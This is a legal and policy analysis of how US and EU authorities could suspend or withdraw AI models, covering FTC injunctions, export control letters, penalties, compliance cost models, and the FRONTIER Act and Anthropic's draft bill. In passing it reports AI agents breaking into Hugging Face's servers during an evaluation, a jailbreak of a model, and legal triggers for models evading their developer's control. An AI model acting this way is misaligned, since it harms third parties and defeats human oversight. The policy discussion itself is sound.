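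### How quickly the FTC can act

The FTC usually investigates for months before it brings a case, and a company that contests the case can appeal to the courts. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency sent its civil subpoenas on 14 October, about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC was still gathering evidence at that point and had not asked a court to stop anything.

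The FTC can ask a federal court for an early injunction under section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The U.S. Code lets the judge grant a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction if it would be in the public interest, given the FTC's likelihood of success and the balance of hardships. The FTC does not have to post a bond. In a Supreme Court brief, the FTC (2020) explained that if it obtains such an order for a case it will decide itself, it must file an administrative complaint within 20 days or the order dissolves.

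This route is easier for the FTC than the usual rules are for a private company, because the FTC need not separately prove irreparable harm. Judges can still refuse, as in *Federal Trade Commission v. Loewen et al* (2012), where the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington set out this lighter test and then denied the FTC's renewed request for a restraining order.

FTC lawyers might get a model taken offline within days if they already had test results. If they first had to ask the developer for documents, an emergency would probably be over before they reached a judge. The judge would also have to weigh the losses of everyone who depends on the model. A letter from the Commerce Department, by contrast, takes effect before any judge has seen it.

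### The FTC's current position on AI

The FTC's recent record would help a developer resist. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chair, dissented, arguing that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the resulting order, finding that its complaint had "failed to satisfy the legal requirements of the FTC Act", according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair.

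Deletion has also become less popular at the FTC. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see it as one of "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). A settlement with the dating app OkCupid, released the same day, required no deletion. In April, Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should not be an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

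In July the FTC proposed a policy that would treat secretly steering a model's answers toward an ideological or other hidden goal as a possible violation of section 5, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The policy has little bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

The Hugging Face breach changed Ferguson's emphasis more than his legal theory. At a Reuters event in September, he said that existing law makes companies responsible for what their agents do, and compared an agent to a tool told to do a job. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, treats this as a marked shift from the Rytr dissent. But the two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into another company. A developer whose customers misuse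 its model can still cite the dissent.

### The four test orders under both powers

Section 606 gives the government a workable but crude way to order a general shutdown in wartime, and almost no way to do so in peacetime. The FTC could seek an early injunction at any time, but it would probably lose if the model was popular and only a few users were causing harm. FTC cases more often end in a settlement, so the company would more likely promise to improve its safeguards.

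Neither power suits a ban on foreigners using an AI model. In wartime, the president could close the stations where undersea cables come ashore, but that would also stop much of the country's other foreign traffic, and a Brazilian engineer in Ohio could still use the model. The FTC protects consumers from harmful practices, and serving a foreign customer is not in itself unfair. The FTC might get an order closing known fraudsters' accounts, wherever they live.

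Of the possible orders, a weights takedown most resembles the FTC's deletion settlements. The agency could ask a court to make the developer remove the files, and might argue that publishing weights that help people make a virus is likely to injure the public. It would have to show that a court can order the removal of a lawfully trained model, and the developer would probably object on First Amendment grounds. Using section 606 to close the website's data centre would also take down everything else on the site. Neither step would remove existing copies.

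Both powers would be more useful against a model running inside its developer's company. In wartime, the president could close the cable connections to the data centre. Doing so would not stop the model, but it would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face's servers. The FTC could build on its data-security cases, in which it has argued that failing to take reasonable precautions with consumers' data is unfair. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided a break-in caused by another company's experiment. But a judge would be more likely to order OpenAI to contain its agents properly than to stop running the model.

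## How legal uncertainty shapes voluntary compliance

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's letter within hours, although it had good grounds to argue that the letter was unlawful. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its newest model because officials asked it to, without an order. A company can sensibly do either even if it expects to win in court, because it has to consider the penalties if it disobeys and loses, how long a ruling will take, and how else the government might retaliate.

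### What a company risks by refusing

The DPA has by far the lightest penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for Title I, someone who wilfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set those limits in 1950 and has never raised them.

IEEPA carries harsher penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023), the government can impose civil fines without proving that anyone acted wilfully. Officials adjust the statute's $250,000 limit for inflation, and the Treasury's sanctions rules set it at $377,700 (*31 C.F.R. § 535.701*).

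The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for the Export Control Reform Act sets similar fines. The civil limit was originally $300,000, and BIS's *Penalties* page gives it as $374,474 from January 2025. But Commerce can also revoke a company's export licences and bar it from exporting controlled items. A company convicted of violating an export control forfeits the proceeds and any property it used in the violation, which for a hosted model might include the servers.

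| Maximum penalty | DPA, Title I | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine per violation | None | $377,700, or twice the transaction if greater | $374,474, or twice the transaction if greater |
| Criminal fine | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Prison | 1 year | 20 years | 20 years |

The civil fines apply to each violation, and neither statute explains how to count violations by an online service. If each foreign account counted as a separate violation, a developer that kept serving 10,000 foreign accounts after an export control letter could face fines of about $3.7 billion. The developer could contest them at the formal hearing that Commerce must hold before it imposes any civil penalty under the 2018 Act.

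A temporary denial order is a quicker threat, because BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company if it needs to prevent an imminent or continuing violation. The order can last up to 180 days and be renewed. It typically bars the company from any transaction covered by the export rules, and other businesses may not take part in such exports with it. This could hurt a developer that sends weights to data centres abroad or employs foreign engineers far more than a fine would.

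The law also protects companies that obey. Section 707 of the DPA shields a company from damages for complying with an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid (Baker, 2021, *A DPA for the 21st Century*). A customer could not sue the company for breach of contract, though Baker thinks the section does not cover claims for injury or other torts. IEEPA similarly protects companies that comply in good faith. A company that refuses has no such protection, so its executives have to rely on their lawyers being right.

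### Comparing the costs of complying, suing and refusing

A rough calculation shows how these risks combine. Suppose the government orders a developer to withdraw a hosted model. All the numbers are invented:

- The model earns $10 million a day (*r*).
- The order will last 60 days unless a court suspends it (*D*).
- A court will rule after 20 days (*t*).
- There is a 30 per cent chance that the court upholds the order (*p*).
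- If the company has disobeyed and the court upholds the order, the penalty is $1 billion (*F*). This includes whatever value the company puts on the risk of prison for its executives.
- A lawsuit will annoy officials and cost the company $100 million in lost contracts and unfavourable decisions (*A*). Outright refusal will cost it $500 million in the same way (*B*).

If the company complies quietly, it loses 60 days' revenue, or $600 million.

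If the company complies and sues, it is certain to lose the first 20 days' revenue, which is $200 million. It also has a 30 per cent chance of losing the other 40 days' revenue, which adds $120 million on average. Including the $100 million cost of annoying officials, the expected cost is $420 million.

If the company refuses, it keeps earning revenue until the court rules. It then has a 30 per cent chance of paying the $1 billion penalty and losing $400 million in revenue over the remaining 40 days, an expected loss of $420 million. Adding $500 million for the effects of angering officials brings the total expected cost to $920 million.

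In symbols, the three costs are:

- comply quietly: *rD*
- comply and sue: *r*[*t* + *p*(*D* − *t*)] + *A*
- refuse: *p*[*F* + *r*(*D* − *t*)] + *B*

With these numbers, the company should obey and sue. Two changes of circumstance give different answers:

| Situation (costs in $ million) | Comply quietly | Comply and sue | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order will last 60 days | 600 | **420** | 920 |
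| The company expects to negotiate an end to it in 18 days | **180** | 280 | 800 |
| A weak DPA order will last 60 days, and the company does little government business | 600 | 290 | **195** |

In the second situation, the court would rule too late to help, so a lawsuit would only annoy people the company is negotiating with. The third situation assumes that the court has a 10 per cent chance of upholding the order, that the company would pay $50 million to avoid the penalty, and that officials can do much less damage ($50 million after a lawsuit and $150 million after a refusal). Refusal costs the least there only because so many of these assumptions are favourable to the company.

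Suing is worthwhile when the expected revenue saved, *r*(1 − *p*)(*D* − *t*), is greater than *A*. In the first situation, this is true only if the order lasts more than about 34 days. But if a judge could grant a temporary restraining order after three days, suing over the 18-day order would cost $175 million, slightly less than complying quietly.

The same reasoning explains why a company might agree to a voluntary request. Suppose officials ask it to limit a new release for 12 days, at a cost of $5 million a day, or $60 million in total. If it declines, it may receive the 60-day order, which would cost it at least $420 million however it responds. Even ignoring any annoyance a refusal would cause, the company should agree if it thinks the chance of an order is more than one in seven.

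Even if everyone knew that the order would fail in court, the company would still lose 20 days' revenue while it waited for a ruling and bear the cost of antagonizing officials, a total of $300 million. It should therefore agree to the request if the chance of an order is above one in five. If courts are slow and companies obey while they wait, a threat with no legal basis is almost as effective as one with a respectable basis.

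De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that developers made a judgement of this kind in the summer of 2026, "likely calculating that resisting costs more than complying". Real companies would have to guess most of the numbers, and some executives would not assign a dollar value to prison at all. The calculation also leaves out the simplest reason to comply, that the company thinks the model is dangerous.

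### Anthropic's compliance in June 2026

Anthropic's situation in June most resembled the second row of the table. The letter had no end date, but the company had reason to expect a short interruption. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, which suggests that it hoped to persuade officials to reverse the decision. Its older models were still running, so it kept some of its revenue.

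The penalties for refusing were also severe. A denial order could have affected the company's other models. A quick win in court was uncertain because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. Complying and negotiating was probably the least damaging choice. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days.

In March, by contrast, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon ten days after Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. This is consistent with the calculation, because the government had already told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which left the company less goodwill to protect, and months of negotiation had failed. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit is also consistent with it. Legion said the loss of Fable 5 threatened its existence, and as a small software company it had little goodwill to lose at the Commerce Department.

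Such a calculation is easy to infer in hindsight, though, and Anthropic may have had other motives. Transformer notes that the company has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. A company with that view might obey even an order it thought mistaken, to avoid undermining the principle.

Anthropic lost revenue by complying quietly, and it also accepted stricter filters on Fable 5 and promised the government access to future models before release. A court that set the letter aside would not have required either concession.

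### When the government asks and when it orders

Baker made the general point five years earlier that, at least sometimes, "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. In his example, COVID-19 vaccine production, the Biden administration got most of what it wanted by talking to manufacturers and giving some contracts priority, and did not need the DPA's much broader allocation power. The manufacturers knew that the power existed and that the president was willing to use the Act.

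Rozenshtein applied this to Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026, arguing that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. But Anthropic refused despite the threat. Such threats work less well on a company that considers the demand wrong in principle.

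When officials ask a company to withdraw a model instead of ordering it to, they do not have to name a statute, make formal findings or show a judge their evidence. If the company agrees, it has no order to challenge, so the government can't lose a case. A request can also cover things that no statute clearly reaches, such as a model a developer uses only internally.

An order is more useful than a request when a company has already refused or there is no time to negotiate. The administration seems to have tried persuasion first in June. An official told Axios that it had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and the letter came afterwards. Some developers might prefer an order if they are willing to withdraw a model but have promised customers uninterrupted service. Unlike a request, an order under the DPA protects them from those customers' claims for damages.

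The government also risks losing in court. If a court had held in June that using a hosted model is not an export, every other developer would have learned that a similar letter was probably unlawful. Officials who rely on a doubtful power therefore have a reason to use it rarely and to settle before a judge rules. Commerce withdrew its letter a week after Legion sued. The changes Anthropic had agreed to may fully explain the timing, but the withdrawal also left Commerce's interpretation untested, so it can still threaten developers with similar letters.

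Uncertainty can discourage the government too. Baker suggests that presidents may hesitate to use the allocation power because its wording is so broad. He wanted Congress to clarify it before an emergency. Otherwise, officials and companies might spend the first days of a crisis arguing about what the law allows.

### Where goodwill is weakest

A request to withdraw a model works best when the company agrees that the model is dangerous, and in June Anthropic did not agree. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share, but a company that sees no evidence has little reason to give up its newest product. The problem is worse for a model that runs only inside the company, because officials may not know there is anything to ask about. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, the company's own staff decided the evaluation could continue.

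Cost matters too, and withdrawing a model usually costs more than delaying one. Customers waiting for a new model still have the old one, but products built on a released model may fail when it is withdrawn. De Mooy observes that every customer affected by the June shutdown learned that the government could switch off a critical supplier without warning. Some will presumably want a second supplier, whatever the developer does next.

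That gives competitors a chance to win customers. If 5 per cent of the customers of the $10-million-a-day model moved to a competitor during an 18-day withdrawal and never returned, the developer would lose about $183 million a year from then on, slightly more than the $180 million it lost during the withdrawal. A company might therefore agree to withdraw a model only if its competitors withdrew similar ones at the same time. The competitors may also be foreign. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

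Voluntary compliance may also come too late if a company has already published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Officials would need the company's cooperation before publication.

### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

President Trump set up the main arrangement in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

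The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

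The 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, Just Security points out, although news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order does not define who the partners are or limit how long they can have the model to themselves. According to the Brennan Center, nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out while officials still have objections. The developer can apparently release the model anyway, but it risks legal and financial retaliation.

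The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This reassured developers less than it might have, because the order also preserves each department's existing legal authority. Commerce could therefore send the letter to Anthropic without contradicting the order's text, even if the letter contradicted its spirit.

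The arrangement has other gaps. It concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological virus would not be covered for that reason alone. It depends on a planned release, so a model the developer keeps for itself might never enter the process. The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage would also be less complete if major developers declined to take part. The order does not mention withdrawing a model after release.

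The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early indication of how requests would work. On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI announced that at the government's request it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to make the model openly available that day. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had agreed to delay a model the public did not yet have, which is much easier than withdrawing one already in use.

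The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a month later, seeking the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

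None of these arrangements is known to include a promise to withdraw a released model. The executive order has no such provision, and OpenAI agreed only to a delay. The secret framework could contain such a promise, though the order called only for a process that operates before release. Anthropic's promise to the government in June covered access to future models. If officials want a released model withdrawn, they will probably have to ask the company at the time.

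### Whether a section 708 agreement could contain a promise to withdraw

Section 708 of the DPA offers a more formal way to make such a promise in advance. It lets the president consult companies and approve "voluntary agreements and plans of action" among them. Its main attraction is protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If several AI developers agreed to take similar models off the market, customers or prosecutors might accuse them of acting as a cartel.

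Baker describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the section in August 2020 to sponsor an agreement that let manufacturers coordinate the production and distribution of protective equipment, vaccines and other medical supplies during the pandemic. FEMA's head had to find that the agreement was necessary to help provide for the national defense. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies were protected only for activities that FEMA had approved. Meetings were open to the public by default, but FEMA used its power to close them to protect trade secrets.

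An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. For example, four developers could promise to suspend any hosted model within 24 hours if a named official finds that criminals are using it to hack into hospitals. The agreement could require the other developers to check their own models for the same weakness and suspend any that have it. Each developer would then have less reason to fear losing customers to a rival with an equally dangerous model. The agreement could also specify what evidence the official must provide and when the suspension ends.

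As with Title I, the legal objection would be that this agreement would take a service away, whereas FEMA used its agreement to get supplies to people who needed them. The objection is weaker here because the companies would be acting voluntarily and the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The most likely challenger would be a customer who lost access and argued that the antitrust protection did not apply. The government would have a reasonable answer if the agreement covered specific threats to infrastructure, but a poor one if it let the developers suspend models whenever they liked.

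A section 708 agreement could therefore probably include a promise to withdraw a model, but it could not guarantee that the company would keep it. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that disputed the danger might leave. The procedure is also complicated, and Baker thinks the section reads as though a roomful of lawyers wrote it to deter anyone from using it. Because the procedure is slow, the government would have to negotiate an agreement well before an emergency.

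### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

Ball and Frazier argued in May 2026 that voluntary review is lawful and sufficient. They proposed that developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models two or three weeks before general release. If the tests showed a serious danger, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others repair their systems. They thought developers would agree because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after bypassing federal testing, and because cooperation might prevent stricter rules.

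This argument is good for a new model, because the developer loses a few weeks of sales but gains some protection from blame, and the defenders gain time. It works less well after release, when the defenders lack time and the developer has much more to lose. Ball and Frazier's plan gives officials nothing to use against a company that keeps a dangerous model online.

Other writers think that the review stopped being voluntary almost at once. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it licensing in practice. It argues that the letter to Anthropic, the limited release of GPT-5.6, the approval in July and the secret framework together created a licensing system, though it accepts that no single step did. It also thinks that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article in Lawfare, so the two should not count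 as independent opinions. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The current arrangement is not strictly a licensing system, because no American developer breaks the law by releasing a model without a licence. Licensing is a more persuasive description of how companies behave. By the government's account, one company refused a request and received an order. Another received a request two weeks later and agreed. Two cases are weak evidence of a permanent system, and the claim would be considerably weaker if a developer released a model over official objections and suffered no consequences. Until that happens, other developers have good reason to assume that refusing would harm them.

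Legal uncertainty also makes favouritism easier. With no published criteria, an official can be lenient with one developer and strict with another without having to explain the difference. In hypothetical examples from the Center for American Progress, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart, or holds back a model to help a company in which the president's family has invested. Just Security argues that large developers may like an informal system because they have access to the White House and smaller competitors do not. Within a day of the order, one law firm was already advising clients to position themselves as trusted partners.

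PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in June that some people in the tech industry would now prefer regulation of the kind Biden had introduced. Companies can plan for a published rule, even a strict one.

The danger of a clear power is that officials will use it too often. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a release could extract concessions from the developer. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones might concern what the model is allowed to say. A developer whose revenue depended on approval would find it hard to refuse.

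The earlier calculation partly supports this worry. When the 60-day order has a 30 per cent chance of surviving in court, the company does better to sue. If Congress passed a statute that raised the chance to 90 per cent, suing would cost $660 million and complying quietly would cost $600 million, so the company would comply. Judges would then review fewer orders, and any that officials had issued for bad reasons could go unreviewed.

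Both dangers come from letting officials act without giving reasons or meeting a deadline, which can happen whether or not their legal power is clear. De Mooy suggests that a developer should be able to release its model when the review period ends unless officials name a legal authority for stopping the release and explain their decision in writing. A statute could impose the same conditions on withdrawal orders. An informal request has no such conditions, and a company that agrees to one has no decision to appeal.

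## What proposed laws would change

Two bills before Congress would change what the government can do about a dangerous model, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of a third. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to people who use American technology over the internet. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would give the government an express power to stop a model and set conditions on using that power.

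The week after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reviewed an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. It argued that the incident showed the need for a transparent and legally sound way to handle such risks. It thought Congress should not pass the draft without somewhat stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws.

### Extending export law to remote use

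Lutnick's letter was vulnerable because a customer who receives only a model's answers may not have received an export. The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* would remove much of that doubt by letting Commerce control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act. Foreign entities would need a licence to reach controlled items through a cloud service or similar network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

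The House passed its bill, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a few weeks earlier. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

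The rest of the export system would presumably stay as it is. BIS could still act by letter, with no end date and limited court review, and a developer that could not identify its foreign users would still have to cut off all users.

BIS could reduce some of the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export classification system, once it has identified the technical features of a model that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models might prompt a letter. Commerce has also issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power, according to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026). If existing law supports that rule, the bill would add less than it seemed to in January, though the rule covers renting chips, which is different from querying a model.

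### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the main AI safety bill in Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

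Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of these:

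- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

In an emergency, the Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too imminent to wait, and would have to explain why in writing. The order would bind the developer on receipt and last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

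The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A decision is due within 30 days of the request. Until there is a final order, no court may review or suspend the provisional one, except on certain constitutional claims. The federal trial court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

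The penalties are heavier than those in the DPA. A developer that disobeyed would face a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, which could cancel out the revenue of the model in the earlier example that earns $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would give the government clear authority for most of the four test orders. The Secretary could order a general shutdown, or restrict access for "particular persons or categories of persons", which would cover a foreign-access ban. The power over internal use matters most, because existing law gives the government almost none. The bill would also make large developers report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, so officials would be more likely to learn of such risks. A weights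 takedown would remain the hardest of the four, because an order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the file.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer stretch the DPA or IEEPA to cover such a risk. Officials could still try an export control letter against a model whose dangers they considered serious but not catastrophic, and the developer would then have fewer protections. The June jailbreak might have fallen into that category, since by Anthropic's account it exposed a few minor flaws, far below the bill's threshold.

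### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had asked for such a power before it received Lutnick's letter. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment shows that it poses unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

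Anthropic published a framework for Congress two days before the letter. It would apply to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and would cover their models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold (Quartz, 2026). The risks it addresses include AI that speeds up the development of further AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as this framework.

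Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the text as 37 pages long and unfinished, with some penalties and time limits in brackets or blank. Its thresholds for deaths and damage match the FRONTIER Act's, and it covers bioweapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The main difference is that Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

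In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why many safety advocates objected to the draft. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who test the model. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model online. His complaint seems slightly unfair, because the court would weigh these harms only if Commerce had shown an imminent risk of catastrophe. However, the instruction to consider the harms of an order does tilt the decision towards the developer.

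Critics also disliked the draft's provisions on evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license evaluators. Hashim adds that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, while preventing states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. But he considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI-accelerated research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

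Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model. He is right about the states. At the federal level, the draft would end Commerce's ability to cut off access with a letter, at least where the stated danger was catastrophic, but that letter was legally doubtful. The draft would also give the government a narrow new power against dangers with no foreign element, which existing law does little to address.

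The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's June proposal. A model can present "unacceptable risks" long before a catastrophe is imminent, and under the draft, the third-party assessment Amodei wanted to rely on would carry no special weight in court. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text translated the June ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that lawmakers treat such a draft as a statement of what the company is asking for. Cimino has said that Anthropic will revise the wording on state laws.

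### The European Commission's power

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how American state laws and international rules have both come to emphasize published safety frameworks. The European Union has gone further than Congress on withdrawal. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 lets it request that a company restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission must consider the step necessary and appropriate, but it does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and the article sets no end date.

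The procedure is slower than a letter from the Commerce Department. The European Commission would normally ask for documents first. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then open a "structured dialogue", in which the company may offer safeguards that the Commission can make binding. The company has a right to be heard, usually with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can act first in urgent cases. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

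### An attack on a Friday evening

Suppose federal officials discover that hackers are using a hosted model to break into hospital networks across several states, and hospitals are already turning ambulances away. Most developers would close the hackers' accounts as soon as officials called. But this model's developer cannot find them all and refuses to take the model offline because it believes the hackers could do the same with other tools.

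| | Earliest binding order | What the developer could do on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Friday night, for foreign users only | Sue, negotiate, or restore access for Americans it has verified |
| FRONTIER Act | Friday night | Fix the problem, ask for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted |
| Anthropic's draft | When a judge grants Commerce's petition | Oppose the petition or, if the judge has already ruled, ask for the order to be lifted |
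| EU AI Act | Probably not that weekend, and only for the European market | Reply to the Commission |

The Remote Access Security Act would help only if the hackers were foreign, or if officials had good reason to think so. Commerce could then send much the same letter as it did on 12 June, and could better answer the claim that access is not an export. If the hackers turned out to be in the United States, the letter would not cover them, although the developer might still cut off all users.

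Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could serve a provisional order that night after writing down why there was no time for notice. A large attack on hospitals could plausibly cause more than 50 serious injuries. The government might have more trouble with the rest of the definition because, if people were directing the attack, it would have to show that the model was helping with a cyber weapon in a way that was not publicly available, which this developer disputes.

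If the developer asked for a hearing on Monday, the Secretary's decision would be due 33 days after the order. The developer of a model earning $10 million a day would lose $330 million before a court could consider whether the evidence was good enough. The provisional order would lapse a week after the decision unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. Lutnick's letter lasted 18 days, so under this timetable it would have ended before an ordinary legal challenge could begin. The developer's quickest way to get the order lifted would be to fix the problem, because the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed and must answer an application to lift it within 14 days.

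Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce Department lawyers would spend Friday night writing a court petition. A judge can hear an urgent case on a weekend and might act within hours if the evidence is strong. But the judge would have to weigh the losses to every user and could not simply accept the department's view of the danger, so the model could easily still be online on Monday.

An outside evaluator's warning might not come faster. Both the FRONTIER Act and the draft set a 72-hour limit for reporting an imminent risk, so an evaluator that recognised the danger on Friday evening might not report it until Monday evening. The FRONTIER Act also requires evaluators to report as soon as practicable, which in an attack like this should mean much sooner. Amodei's original proposal also depends on outside assessment, which suits deciding whether to release a model better than responding to an attack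 in progress.

### Arguments against an express power

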